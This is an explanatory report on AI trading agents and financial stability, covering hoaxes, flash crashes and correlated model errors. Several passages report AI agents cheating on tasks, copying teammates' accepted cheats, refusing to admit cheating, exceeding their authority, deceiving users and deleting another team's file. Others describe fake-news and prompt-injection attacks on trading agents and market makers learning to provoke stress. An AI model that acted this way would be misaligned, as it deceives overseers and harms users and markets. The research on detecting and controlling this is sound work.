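Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, but 34% of the agents that then saw the rejected cheat still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

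A trading firm could create similar conditions by letting agents read a shared log of orders that passed the compliance check. If one agent found a way around the check, the others could see in the log the method it used and that the order had passed. This is only an analogy, since Vaid used only programming tasks and planted the first cheat in most experiments.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a file another team was using. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

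| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The choice of model clearly matters, even between models from one developer, but a low score on one test does not guarantee honesty on another. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI had not prompted any of them to cheat. It treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

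### From tests to live trading

In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the view that a model that cheats in minor ways may also cheat in more serious settings. The warning is reasonable, but there is only weak evidence that a model's score on one task predicts its score on another. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, the reverse of Vaid's own ranking. A firm choosing a model for trading would learn more from testing it with the firm's own instructions, tools and market rules.

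Tests are more useful for finding the conditions that make misconduct likely. Models broke rules more often when they had threatening prompts, aggressive personas or colleagues who had already broken the rules. In a retail account, the customer sets some of these conditions. Astra's orders were rejected at more than four times the rate with an aggressive persona than with a conservative one, a larger gap than the overall difference between Astra and Kimi K3.

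Test rates do not translate directly into live rates. If 150,000 agents each completed one task a day and cheated 0.8% of the time, they would cheat 1,200 times a day. But every one of Vaid's problems offered an opportunity to cheat, and real trading agents may rarely receive an inside tip. On the other hand, real agents may run for months, while the sessions in *TradeGauntlet* lasted 12 minutes. Vaid found that 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. The gap nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, so restarting agents regularly might reduce repeat cheating.

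A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI acknowledges that this limits what its alignment evaluations of GPT-6 Astra can show. In a trading scenario, a model may follow the rules more carefully if it suspects a safety test, or break them more freely if it thinks the scenario is fictional.

Records of real behaviour avoid some of these problems. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases from several sources, including METR's own evaluations. In 25 of them, an agent exceeded its authority and deceived someone. In five of these, the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. For a trading firm, this means comparing an agent's explanation with the messages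 it received and the orders it sent. For example, a manager who had seen Sally's message to Alpha would have known about the tip without asking.

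## False information aimed at AI traders

The learner in Byrd's social media experiment misled another program with posts rather than orders. An outsider can do the same to any trading agent that reads news or social media. AFM's *Human involvement and clear responsibility crucial when deploying AI in capital markets* (2026) warns that manipulation may shift from the market to the information that trading models use. One fake report could set off hundreds of algorithms within seconds.

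False news gives a manipulator some advantages over spoofing. Nobody can trade against a fake report, as they can against a fake order, and the manipulator's own trades may look ordinary to an exchange that monitors orders.

False data can cause a lasting bias if it enters a model during training, or distort particular decisions if it enters during trading. AFM is concerned about both because trading firms increasingly use social media and other unregulated sources. It cites the company Profound's analysis of 680 million AI citations, which found that major AI systems often rely on sites where anyone can post. Reddit alone accounted for over 6% of the citations given by the search engine Perplexity. Someone could therefore influence a trading model by posting on such sites, without access to the model itself.

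### Why speed penalises checking

Dugast and Foucault (2014) modelled the choice a trader faces when news arrives. The trader can act at once and risk trading on false news, or check the news first and risk the price moving in the meantime.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a report implies a share trading at $100 is worth only $90. Owners who sell at once get $97 on average. By the time anyone has checked the report, the price is $91. If 95% of such reports are true, selling at once gains $7 a share when the report is true and loses $3 when it is false, for an average gain of $6.50. Checking first gains $1 when the report is true, or 95 cents on average. Selling at once is better if more than a third of such reports are true.

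In Dugast and Foucault's model, more traders act on news without checking it when the news is more reliable. A hoax can therefore do the most damage in a source that traders have good reason to trust. More traders also skip the check when fast trading technology is cheaper. Dugast and Foucault conclude that cheaper technology makes prices more informative overall but also causes more large price moves that quickly reverse.

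### Three false reports that moved markets

On 25 August 2000, a press-release service issued a fake announcement of bad news about Emulex, a California technology company. According to *Litigation Release No. 16671* (2000) from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the announcement went out at 9:30 a.m. and a news service ran a headline based on it at 10:13. In the next 16 minutes, the share price fell from $103.94 to $43.00, cutting the company's market value by $2.2 billion. Nasdaq halted trading at 10:29 after learning from Emulex that the announcement was false, and the shares closed at $105.75.

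The hoaxer, Mark Jakob, made over $241,000. He had bet beforehand that the price would fall, but most of the profit came from shares he bought after the crash and sold three days later. A judge sentenced him to 44 months in prison, as the SEC reported in *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001).

On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks* puts the tweet at 1:08 p.m. The Dow Jones index fell 143 points, or 1%, in two minutes and had recovered by 1:18. KQED cites a Reuters estimate that the fall briefly reduced the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, by $136.5 billion.

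Wang and Saxena attribute this fall to automated systems that traded on the headline, but experts disagreed at the time. Some thought computers had reacted to the tweet itself. Others thought people had briefly stopped buying when they read it, and computers had reacted to the pause. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* pointed out that the report never appeared on AP's own news wire, so a quick check was possible.

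On 7 April 2025, US share prices were falling because of new tariffs when a false report spread that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause. NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025) traces the report to a post at about 10:11 a.m. from an account with just over 1,100 followers. An account with 850,000 followers repeated it two minutes later. CNBC then aired it, and Reuters published a headline citing CNBC. According to AFM, the S&P 500 went from a 4.7% loss to a 3.4% gain within minutes. NPR reports that share values swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18. CNBC reported the White House's denial at 10:33, according to PolitiFact.

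AFM uses this episode to illustrate how trading models can amplify a false report, but it cites no trading records. People clearly took part, since traders were cheering on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange at 10:12. The ten-minute window also starts three minutes before the earliest post NPR found, so some traders may have heard the rumour sooner, or prices may already have been rising.

A rule requiring a second source would have helped in 2013, but perhaps not in the other two cases. Several news organisations republished the fake Emulex announcement, and in 2025 Reuters relied on CNBC, which had not confirmed the story. A program that only counted news outlets could have found two reputable ones reporting a claim that neither had checked. Kate Starbird, who studies disinformation, told NPR that checking is slow partly because it is often hard to trace where a claim started.

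### What published trading agents lack

Wang and Saxena's FARSIGHT study examines how language-model agents would handle such reports. It rates 15 academic designs on nine measures, four for coping with market stress and five for resisting attacks. Two reviewers scored the designs separately and agreed on 126 of the 135 ratings.

No paper describes a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model to respond. Fourteen of the designs use news, but none both records the source of its information and requires a second source before trading on it. No design earned full credit on any of the stress measures, and 39 of the 60 stress ratings gave no credit. A running system could still have controls that its paper leaves out.

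These agents are also slow. TradingAgents, the most widely used design, took more than four minutes per decision in its fastest configuration. An agent this slow won't be the first to trade, so it gains little by skipping a check that takes a few seconds.

Wang and Saxena used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to audit the seven designs that have official code releases. They ran the audit three times on each release and checked the main findings against the code. None enforces a position limit or a stop-loss (a rule to sell once a loss reaches a set size) outside the language model. One release, QuantAgent, lacks both the risk agent and the stop-loss that its paper describes. Four save memories to disk without validating them, so a false report could affect trades long after it appears. Two run model-written code directly on the user's computer, where a malicious input could do far more damage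 than a bad trade.

The code was rated better than the paper in 21 of 63 comparisons and worse in three. However, ten of the better ratings reflect only missing code for sending orders, which a user has to add before trading.

### How three models respond to fake news

Wang and Saxena next tested GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, none of which is its developer's strongest model. Each model managed 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or ExxonMobil. Each prompt contained recent prices and the profit or loss on the shares, and the model had to choose whether to buy, sell or hold. Half of the prompts also contained an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company.

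When the report was present, Luna sold in 77% of cases and the other two models sold every time. They sold all or nearly all of the 300 shares. Without the report, Luna never traded. DeepSeek usually sold after a steep price fall if the shares were already losing money, while Gemini sometimes sold and sometimes bought more.

The researchers also tested the models on four real hoaxes. Besides the Emulex and AP hoaxes, they used a 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon and a 2022 tweet from a fake account for the drug company Eli Lilly.

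| Share of decisions to sell | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex announcement | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AP tweet | Under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Pentagon report | Under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Eli Lilly tweet | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna nearly always answered that the AP and Pentagon reports needed confirmation, but it did not say this about the Emulex announcement or most of the reports of an investigation. Gemini seems to have remembered the AP hoax rather than judged the report, and memory would not protect it against a new hoax. When the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and in most of the remaining cases it mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. The 96% in the table is for a version without the name.

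Agents may be harder to fool in practice than the test suggests, because the tested models could not look for confirmation. Selling can also be reasonable for a single investor if most such reports are true, as in the $100 example, but it can cause a crash if hundreds of agents sell at once.

In a follow-up, *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) report that fabricated news succeeded in 62% of attempts against trading agents. Prompt injection, which plants instructions for the agent in the text it reads, succeeded in 14%. A fake news report contains no such instructions, so a filter designed to catch them will miss it. Subtler falsehoods may work less often. *AutoRedTrader* (2026) reports a success rate of about 27% for automatically generated misinformation, though against different agents.

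### How one headline causes a crash

Wang and Saxena simulated an hour of trading in a share worth $100 to find out what many such agents would do together. Each agent managed 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, but the agents started at different times. Each agent bought or sold as often as one of the three tested models had in similar conditions. Other traders bought when the price was below $100 and sold when it was above.

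A fake report of an investigation appeared after ten minutes and reached about 93% of the agents. A flash crash is a very fast, deep fall in prices that largely reverses within minutes, and Wang and Saxena counted a fall of at least 5% as one. Agents that traded like DeepSeek caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200, and all runs with 300 or more. Results for the other two models were similar. In a check with 200 agents, Luna itself made the decisions as prices changed, and the market crashed in nine of ten runs.

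With 400 agents, the price fell by an average of about 9.6% at its lowest point. In the run that Wang and Saxena describe in detail, the price recovered within minutes. The agents' owners still lost 5.2% of their holdings on average, because the agents had sold at low prices. Someone who had bet on a fall before posting the report would have profited without controlling any of the agents.

A few hundred agents are enough to push the price down because their orders all arrive within one decision cycle. The other traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100. If all the agents that receive the report sell, 400 agents put 112,000 shares on the market in four minutes, or 467 a second. The price has to fall about $5.83 before the other traders buy at that rate. If the same shares arrived over ten minutes, the price would have to fall only $2.33. The simulated falls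 were deeper than $5.83, probably because each agent sold everything in one order and several orders sometimes arrived almost together.

The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large companies' shares did not prevent these crashes. In Wang and Saxena's version, trading stops if the price stays for 15 seconds at a limit 5% away from its average over the previous five minutes. The pause was triggered in none of 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' sales arrived over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price, lowering the limit.

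Wang and Saxena also tried three controls on the agents themselves. An automatic halt blocked new orders for ten minutes after an unusually fast fall in price, without waiting for the language model. Hard limits capped each position at 300 shares and stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3%. A source check let an agent act on a report only if a second source confirmed it. The table gives the average deepest price fall with 400 agents that traded like DeepSeek. The last column covers a crash like the one in 2010, which a large seller started without any false news.

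| | Fake headline | Crash started by a large seller |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause only | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Source check only | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits only | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt only | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 9.2% |

Agents that traded like DeepSeek made the large seller's crash worse because they tended to sell when prices fell. The crash was even deeper when they decided every minute instead of every four, with the price falling 35.9%. Agents that traded like Luna did not deepen this crash because they ignored price changes.

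The automatic halt and hard limits together prevented the agents from causing or deepening a flash crash, but each control has weaknesses on its own. With hard limits alone, 6% of headline runs still crashed, because the agents sold before they had lost anything. When the source check failed for half of the 400 agents, 88% of runs crashed. The 2025 episode suggests that such a failure is plausible. The automatic halt stopped trading unnecessarily about 0.6 times per calm hour with DeepSeek's behaviour and 2.4 times with Gemini's.

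The outcome also depends on what happens when an agent reaches its loss limit. When Wang and Saxena replaced the limit with a stop-loss that sold the shares after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks. Each round of sales triggered more agents' stop-losses.

### Identical agents in a thin market

In the main simulation, all the agents follow the same model, sell their whole position at once and work on the same four-minute cycle. Wang and Saxena relaxed each of these assumptions.

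| Change | Runs that crashed with 200 agents | With 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% |
| Five investor personalities | 4% | 100% |
| Each sale split into four orders | 0% | 100% |
| Cycles between one and ten minutes | 0% | 13% |

Varying the cycle made the most difference, but 600 agents still crashed the market in 97% of runs. More variety among agents therefore raises the number needed to cause a crash, but does not rule one out.

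The assumption that all the agents own the same thinly traded share is more doubtful. Each simulated agent holds about $30,000 of it, while the average agentic account at Robinhood held around $1,700 in October. Matching 400 simulated agents would take about 7,000 accounts of that size with all their money in one share. Wang and Saxena found that 1,500 agents could crash a market five times as deep, and they note that this is only about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts. But those 1,500 agents would own $45 million of a single share, close to a fifth of all the money in Robinhood's agentic accounts. At their current size, retail agents are much more likely to crash a small company's shares than Microsoft's.

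The study is weaker evidence about professional trading. Wang and Saxena did not audit any commercial systems, but they argue that these probably have the same weaknesses because their designs are similar and they also prioritise speed. FMSB's account suggests that banks keep language models further from the market and check orders against fixed limits. Those limits might not stop a sale based on false news, because a firm can sell shares it already owns without breaching any of them. A shared news feed could also mislead several firms at once. Wang and Saxena cite a simulation by Ross and colleagues in which language-model traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced an asset together.

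## Similar agents, disappearing liquidity and sudden crashes

The crashes in Wang and Saxena's simulation began when many agents sold at once. How far a price falls also depends on whether anyone keeps buying, and buyers whose programs follow similar rules can all withdraw within seconds. This happened in the best-known crash of an electronic market, which happened without false news or learning algorithms.

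### The Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices were already falling because of worries about Greek government debt. The official account of what happened next, which the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published that September, centres on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index. A fund manager wanted to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against further losses. Its program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

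1. The program started selling at 2:32 p.m. in New York. High-frequency firms were among the first buyers and built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts.
2. These firms rarely hold a position for long. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts, which added to the selling pressure, and the price fell by about 3%.
3. With few other buyers left, the firms began passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7%.
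4. At 2:45:28, the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Selling eased, buyers returned, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed.

The fund manager's program was designed to sell more when trading was heavy, on the assumption that a busy market could safely absorb the sales. But when the fast firms traded with each other, volume rose without any new buyer who wanted to keep the contracts. If volume rises from 20,000 contracts a minute to 60,000, a program that sells 9% of volume raises its sales from 1,800 contracts a minute to 5,400. The fund manager's program sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of that size by the same fund manager had taken more than five hours.

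Liquidity disappeared at the same time. The buy orders waiting in the E-mini's book shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of their level that morning. Many firms' programs for trading individual shares stopped automatically after large price moves so that staff could check for faulty data or excessive losses. Each pause was sensible by itself, but together they left some shares with almost no real bids. Sellers' market orders then traded against placeholder bids as low as one cent, which market makers had posted only to meet a duty to quote. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, made at prices at least 60% away from the securities' earlier values.

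### What caused the crash

The exchange's owner, CME Group, disputed the emphasis on the fund manager, saying that the program accounted for less than 9% of trading while it ran and sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. The official figures support the second point, since the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. But they also show that by then longer-term investors as a group had sold about 30,000 more contracts than they had bought. Without the program, their buying and selling would have roughly balanced.

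Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in a 2017 paper that the fast firms traded in much the same way during the crash as on the three previous days. The firms did not start the crash, but because they usually held few contracts, they could absorb only a small part of such a large sale.

The role of spoofing is also disputed. The official account does not mention it, but in 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. They alleged that his fake sell orders that day were worth up to $200 million and at times made up more than a fifth of all sell orders in the E-mini book. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. However, at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall, he had switched off the program that placed those orders. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin concluded in a 2017 analysis that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused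 the crash. The orders could still have somewhat weakened an already weak market.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) describes the episode as a failure of algorithms with similar rules, which briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) instead lists it among crises driven by human irrationality. The official account fits the first description better, although the fund manager's program, which started the fall, used a crude rule that the fast firms did not share.

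### Why shared errors do not average out

Traders' mistakes tend to cancel out only if they are independent. Ross and colleagues use a simple formula to show what happens when the mistakes are related. They split each agent's order into two parts. Suppose a share worth $120 trades at $100. The corrective part of the order responds to the $20 gap and pushes the price towards $120. The remainder responds to other things, such as a recent trend, a story in the news or how much cash the agent has left. The variance of the average remainder across N agents is

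Var(r̄) = (1 − ρ̄) · σ² / N + ρ̄ · σ²

Here σ² is the variance of one agent's remainder, and ρ̄ is the average correlation between two agents' remainders. The first term, the diversifiable part, shrinks as the number of agents grows, while the second term, the floor, does not depend on that number.

In an experiment with seven language models, Ross and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. The formula then gives these results:

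| Number of agents | Variance if errors were unrelated | Variance with the estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0105 | 0.0155 |
| 8 | 0.0026 | 0.0114 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.0100 |

Suppose each of 400 agents typically buys or sells 100 shares too many, and every 100 shares moves the price by a cent. If the agents' errors are unrelated, the combined error is typically about 2,000 shares, which moves the price by 20 cents. If the correlation between any two agents' errors is 0.5, the combined error is typically about 28,300 shares, which moves the price by $2.83. Doubling the number of agents increases the combined error by 41% when the errors are unrelated, but nearly doubles it when the correlation is 0.5.

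### Do better models make the same mistakes?

To find out what makes models trade alike, Ross and colleagues gave the seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied in value, trend, volatility and analyst opinion. They removed the part of each model's orders that responded to the gap between price and value, then compared the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. The better a pair scored on general benchmarks, the more closely their remainders matched. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

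This is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than it might seem. A model that answers partly at random won't agree closely with any other, so agreement could rise with capability simply because better models are less random. The remainders may also include sensible reactions to the analyst opinions, which all the models received. And the 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they are not independent.

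The floor also depends on the size of the errors. If better models raise the correlation from 0.3 to 0.6 but cut the error variance from 0.04 to 0.01, the floor falls from 0.012 to 0.006. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that capability could affect both, but their comparison by capability covers only the correlation, so it doesn't establish that better models raise the floor.

Their second experiment placed language models in a simulated market with noise traders. The asset's true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later dropped to $90, and the models received a noisy estimate of this value. Prices followed the true value more closely as language models replaced noise traders. With only language models trading, the average pricing error was about $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three, but Gemini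 did best because it traded most aggressively on the gap between the price and its estimate of the value. Agreement among the models helped in this setting because the value they agreed on was roughly accurate.

In the third experiment, every agent received eight comments each round claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. When the true value jumped to $120, an agent that believed the comments would put the value at $96 or less and sell at $100 instead of buying. When only language models traded, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 54% of Haiku's and 68% of Gemini's, whereas all of the models' orders did so when the commentary was harmless.

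The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly tests whether models follow instructions in the text they read. Real investors would rarely face eight unanimous comments in every round. The result best describes what happens when a false belief reaches every agent and nobody corrects it. Ross and colleagues also did not vary the number of agents, which would be the most direct test of their formula.

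Using models from several companies may offer only limited protection. Ross and colleagues divide the remainder into a part shared by a family of models, a part shared by all agents and a part unique to each agent. Suppose these account for 40%, 30% and 30% of the variance. The correlation is then 0.7 if all the agents use the same family, about 0.5 if they divide evenly between two families, and never less than 0.3 however many families they use. All agents may share an error because they read the same news or run out of cash at the same time. Even 0.3 may be too low, because the calculation assumes that the family-specific parts are unrelated, and the first experiment suggests that better models resemble each other across companies. Mixing three models also made little difference in Wang and Saxena's crash simulation.

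### When AI investors run on a fund

Investors can also cause a crisis without being wrong about an asset's value, if each one's best choice depends on what the others do. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper from the European Central Bank, simulated a mutual fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom could take their money out early. An investor who leaves gets $1, but the fund has to sell $1.25 of assets to pay it. An investor who stays gets

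2θ · (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ measures how well the fund's investments do and W is the number of investors who leave. With θ at 0.6, the payoff from staying is as follows:

| Other investors who leave | Payoff from staying |
|---|---|
| 0 | $1.20 |
| 10 | $1.13 |
| 20 | $1.00 |
| 29 | $0.79 |

Staying is better if fewer than 20 others leave, and leaving is better if more than 20 do, so either outcome can be self-fulfilling. This is true whenever θ is between 0.5 and about 0.77. Below that range everyone should leave, and above it everyone should stay.

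Anand and colleagues used two kinds of AI as the 30 investors. The Q-learners all left when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. The language-model investors, which ran on DeepSeek's R1, disagreed in the middle range despite receiving identical prompts. In their written reasoning, some expected the others to stay, some expected them to play safe, and some assumed both were equally likely.

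The researchers then made θ the probability that the fund pays out. Investors who stay get nothing if the fund fails, but enough extra if it succeeds to keep their average payoff the same as before. The language models hardly changed their behavior, but the Q-learners left the fund far too often.

The cause is the learning bias that Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. Suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone stays, so staying is worth $1.60 on average. With a learning rate of 0.1, each failure cuts a learner's estimate of that value by a tenth. Five failures in a row would take the estimate from $1.60 to $0.94, which is less than the $1 from leaving. Such a run is likely to occur over thousands of rounds, and a learner that has almost stopped exploring may never correct its estimate. Leaving is a mistake, because staying would be worth $1.05 on average even if all 29 others left.

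Over-pruning raised profits in Dou and colleagues' market, but here it lowered investors' income and forced the fund to sell assets. This bias was weaker when investors lost less in a failure. Slower learning delayed the problem, but it would eventually have appeared.

Private information had the opposite effect on the language models. When each received a slightly different estimate of θ, they all reasoned that any other agent would leave if its estimate fell below some cutoff. They then behaved much as economic theory predicts. The Q-learners left more often than theory predicts when these estimates were imprecise.

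Better information can also make a run more sudden. Anand and colleagues summarise a model by Danielsson and Uthemann in which AI's speed, skill with information and reliance on common data can make the change from calm to crisis more abrupt. In the fund model, accuracy alone can do this. The theoretical cutoff is about 0.57. If investors' estimates can be off by up to 0.05, a drop in θ from 0.60 to 0.55 raises the share who leave from about 22% to 72%. If the estimates can be off by only 0.01, the same drop raises it from zero to 100%. With the more accurate estimates, the fund loses fewer investors while it is doing well, but has much less warning before they all leave.

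### Do language models follow the crowd?

Herding usually means that many traders take the same action at the same time. Hansen and Lee use a narrower definition, in which an investor herds by ignoring private information to follow the majority. They tested four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon in an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London.

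In the experiment, an asset is worth either $0 or $100. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time and can observe earlier trades. Traders act one at a time, and a market maker updates the price after each trade. (The experiment used a made-up currency, but dollars are simpler here.) There were two main versions:

- In the first, the market maker knows that every trader has a signal. One purchase raises the price from $50 to $70. A trader with a bad signal now values the asset at $50 and should sell. Following one's own signal is always best.
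- In the second, the market maker thinks there is only a 15% chance that traders have any news, so it changes the price less. After two purchases the price is only about $58. A trader with a bad signal can infer from those purchases that the asset is worth about $69 on average, and should buy as well. Herding can therefore be the best choice.

| | Professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| First version: followed the signal | 46% | 61% |
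| First version: made the same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% |
| Second version: followed the signal | 51% | 97% |
| Second version: made the same trade whatever the signal | 12% | 0% |

Most of the other decisions involved not trading on one or both signals. When the language models ignored their signals in the first version, they always traded against the majority.

The models did not trade better than the professionals in every respect. In the second version, herding would have been the best choice in 37% of the models' decisions, but they never did it. They often valued the asset using only their own signal and ignored what others' trades revealed. One agent with a bad signal valued the asset at $30 and bought it at $15.52, even though the price was that low because several others had sold.

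The models herded in 47% of decisions in the second version when Hansen and Lee told them exactly when herding was optimal. Their expected earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Asking them to act as profit-maximising professionals had little effect. A trading firm that tunes its models on trading results could therefore make them herd more often, even if telling them to make money would not.

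The models also sometimes misread unfamiliar signals. When red stood for a good signal and green for a bad one, they bought on bad signals and sold on good ones in about a quarter of decisions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so every time, while the more advanced Claude 3.7 Sonnet coped well. If many agents misread a signal in the same way, their errors would not cancel out.

### Why the results differ

The three studies used different models, but the main reason for their different results is probably what the agents had in common.

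| Agents | What they shared | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Language models in Ross and colleagues | The same commentary about value | They acted together, rightly or wrongly |
| Language models in Anand and colleagues | The same facts, but no knowledge of others' choices | They disagreed when others' choices mattered |
| Q-learners in Anand and colleagues | The same algorithm and similar experience | They left the fund together, often wrongly |
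| Language models in Hansen and Lee | Past trades, but not private signals | They mostly followed their own signals |

Hansen and Lee's result is compatible with a crash caused by shared news. Their agents traded differently from each other because they received different signals. If all the signals came from one news feed, agents that followed them would all buy or all sell, even if each ignored what the others were doing.

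None of the three studies tests whether liquidity would disappear. The market maker in Ross and colleagues' simulation always quotes a 0.5% spread, the one in Hansen and Lee's experiment never refuses a trade, and Anand and colleagues' fund always sells its assets at the same discount. In the 2010 crash, much of the damage came from firms that stopped quoting. A market with similar agents and market makers that stop quoting under stress could be more fragile than any of these experiments suggests.

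### What central banks expect

Central bankers worry about both problems. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that agents could cause a "market meltdown" by all responding to one signal in the same way (The Next Web, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr raised a similar concern in November about traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026).

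The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, has also considered whether AI might cause a crisis to profit from it. Committee member Jonathan Hall suggested that neural networks could learn the value of amplifying a shock, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE speech monsters in the deep* (2024). In April 2025, the committee warned in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* that models might learn that they profit from stress and act to make it more likely.

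A market-making program could learn this without any concept of a crisis. In an invented example, the program earns $1,000 in a normal hour and $10,000 in a stressed one, when spreads are wide. Withdrawing its quotes for half an hour costs it $500 but raises the chance that the next hour is stressed from 1% to 10%. This adds $810 to the next hour's expected profit, so withdrawing is profitable if the program counts later profits. The strategy works only if other market makers don't step in. The closest experimental evidence is Dou's study, in which planning programs learned to create bubbles and profit from their collapse. None of the agents in this section's three studies stood to gain from a crash.

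The committee's assessments have become more urgent, but it has not said that AI trading is a systemic risk today. In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no such risk yet (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The Bank of England's 2026 letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, said that risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", and that the committee had asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. On 12 November 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported Hall's view that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity.

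Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee thinks agents could put pressure on liquidity even when each one works as intended, but that their use in systemically important functions is limited so far.

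An October survey by the Bank and the FCA supports that view. Among financial firms that answered the full survey, 80% used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Business Quarter does not say how many of these agents trade and how many do work that could not crash a market, such as answering customers' questions.

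The Bank is also working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) on a simulation. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) will give rules-based and language-model portfolio managers the same conditions and compare how they allocate money, to identify what makes their decisions more or less alike. The project was still under way in late November 2026 and had not reported any results. Its agents manage portfolios rather than quote prices, so it may reveal more about whether AI investors sell at the same time than about whether they would find buyers.

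## What changes when people supervise less

In the 2010 crash, many trading programs paused so that staff could check whether the prices were real. People still do several jobs like this in electronic markets, even where software places every order. A firm can hand these jobs to software one at a time, and the market loses something different each time.

| Job | What the market may lose without a person doing it |
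|---|---|
| Approving trades | A chance to refuse an order before it does any harm |
| Watching systems | Early warning of faults that nobody planned for |
| Stopping systems | A way to limit the damage when automatic limits fail |
| Judging odd prices | Someone who can tell a malfunction from real news |
| Buying when others sell | Demand that slows a fall |

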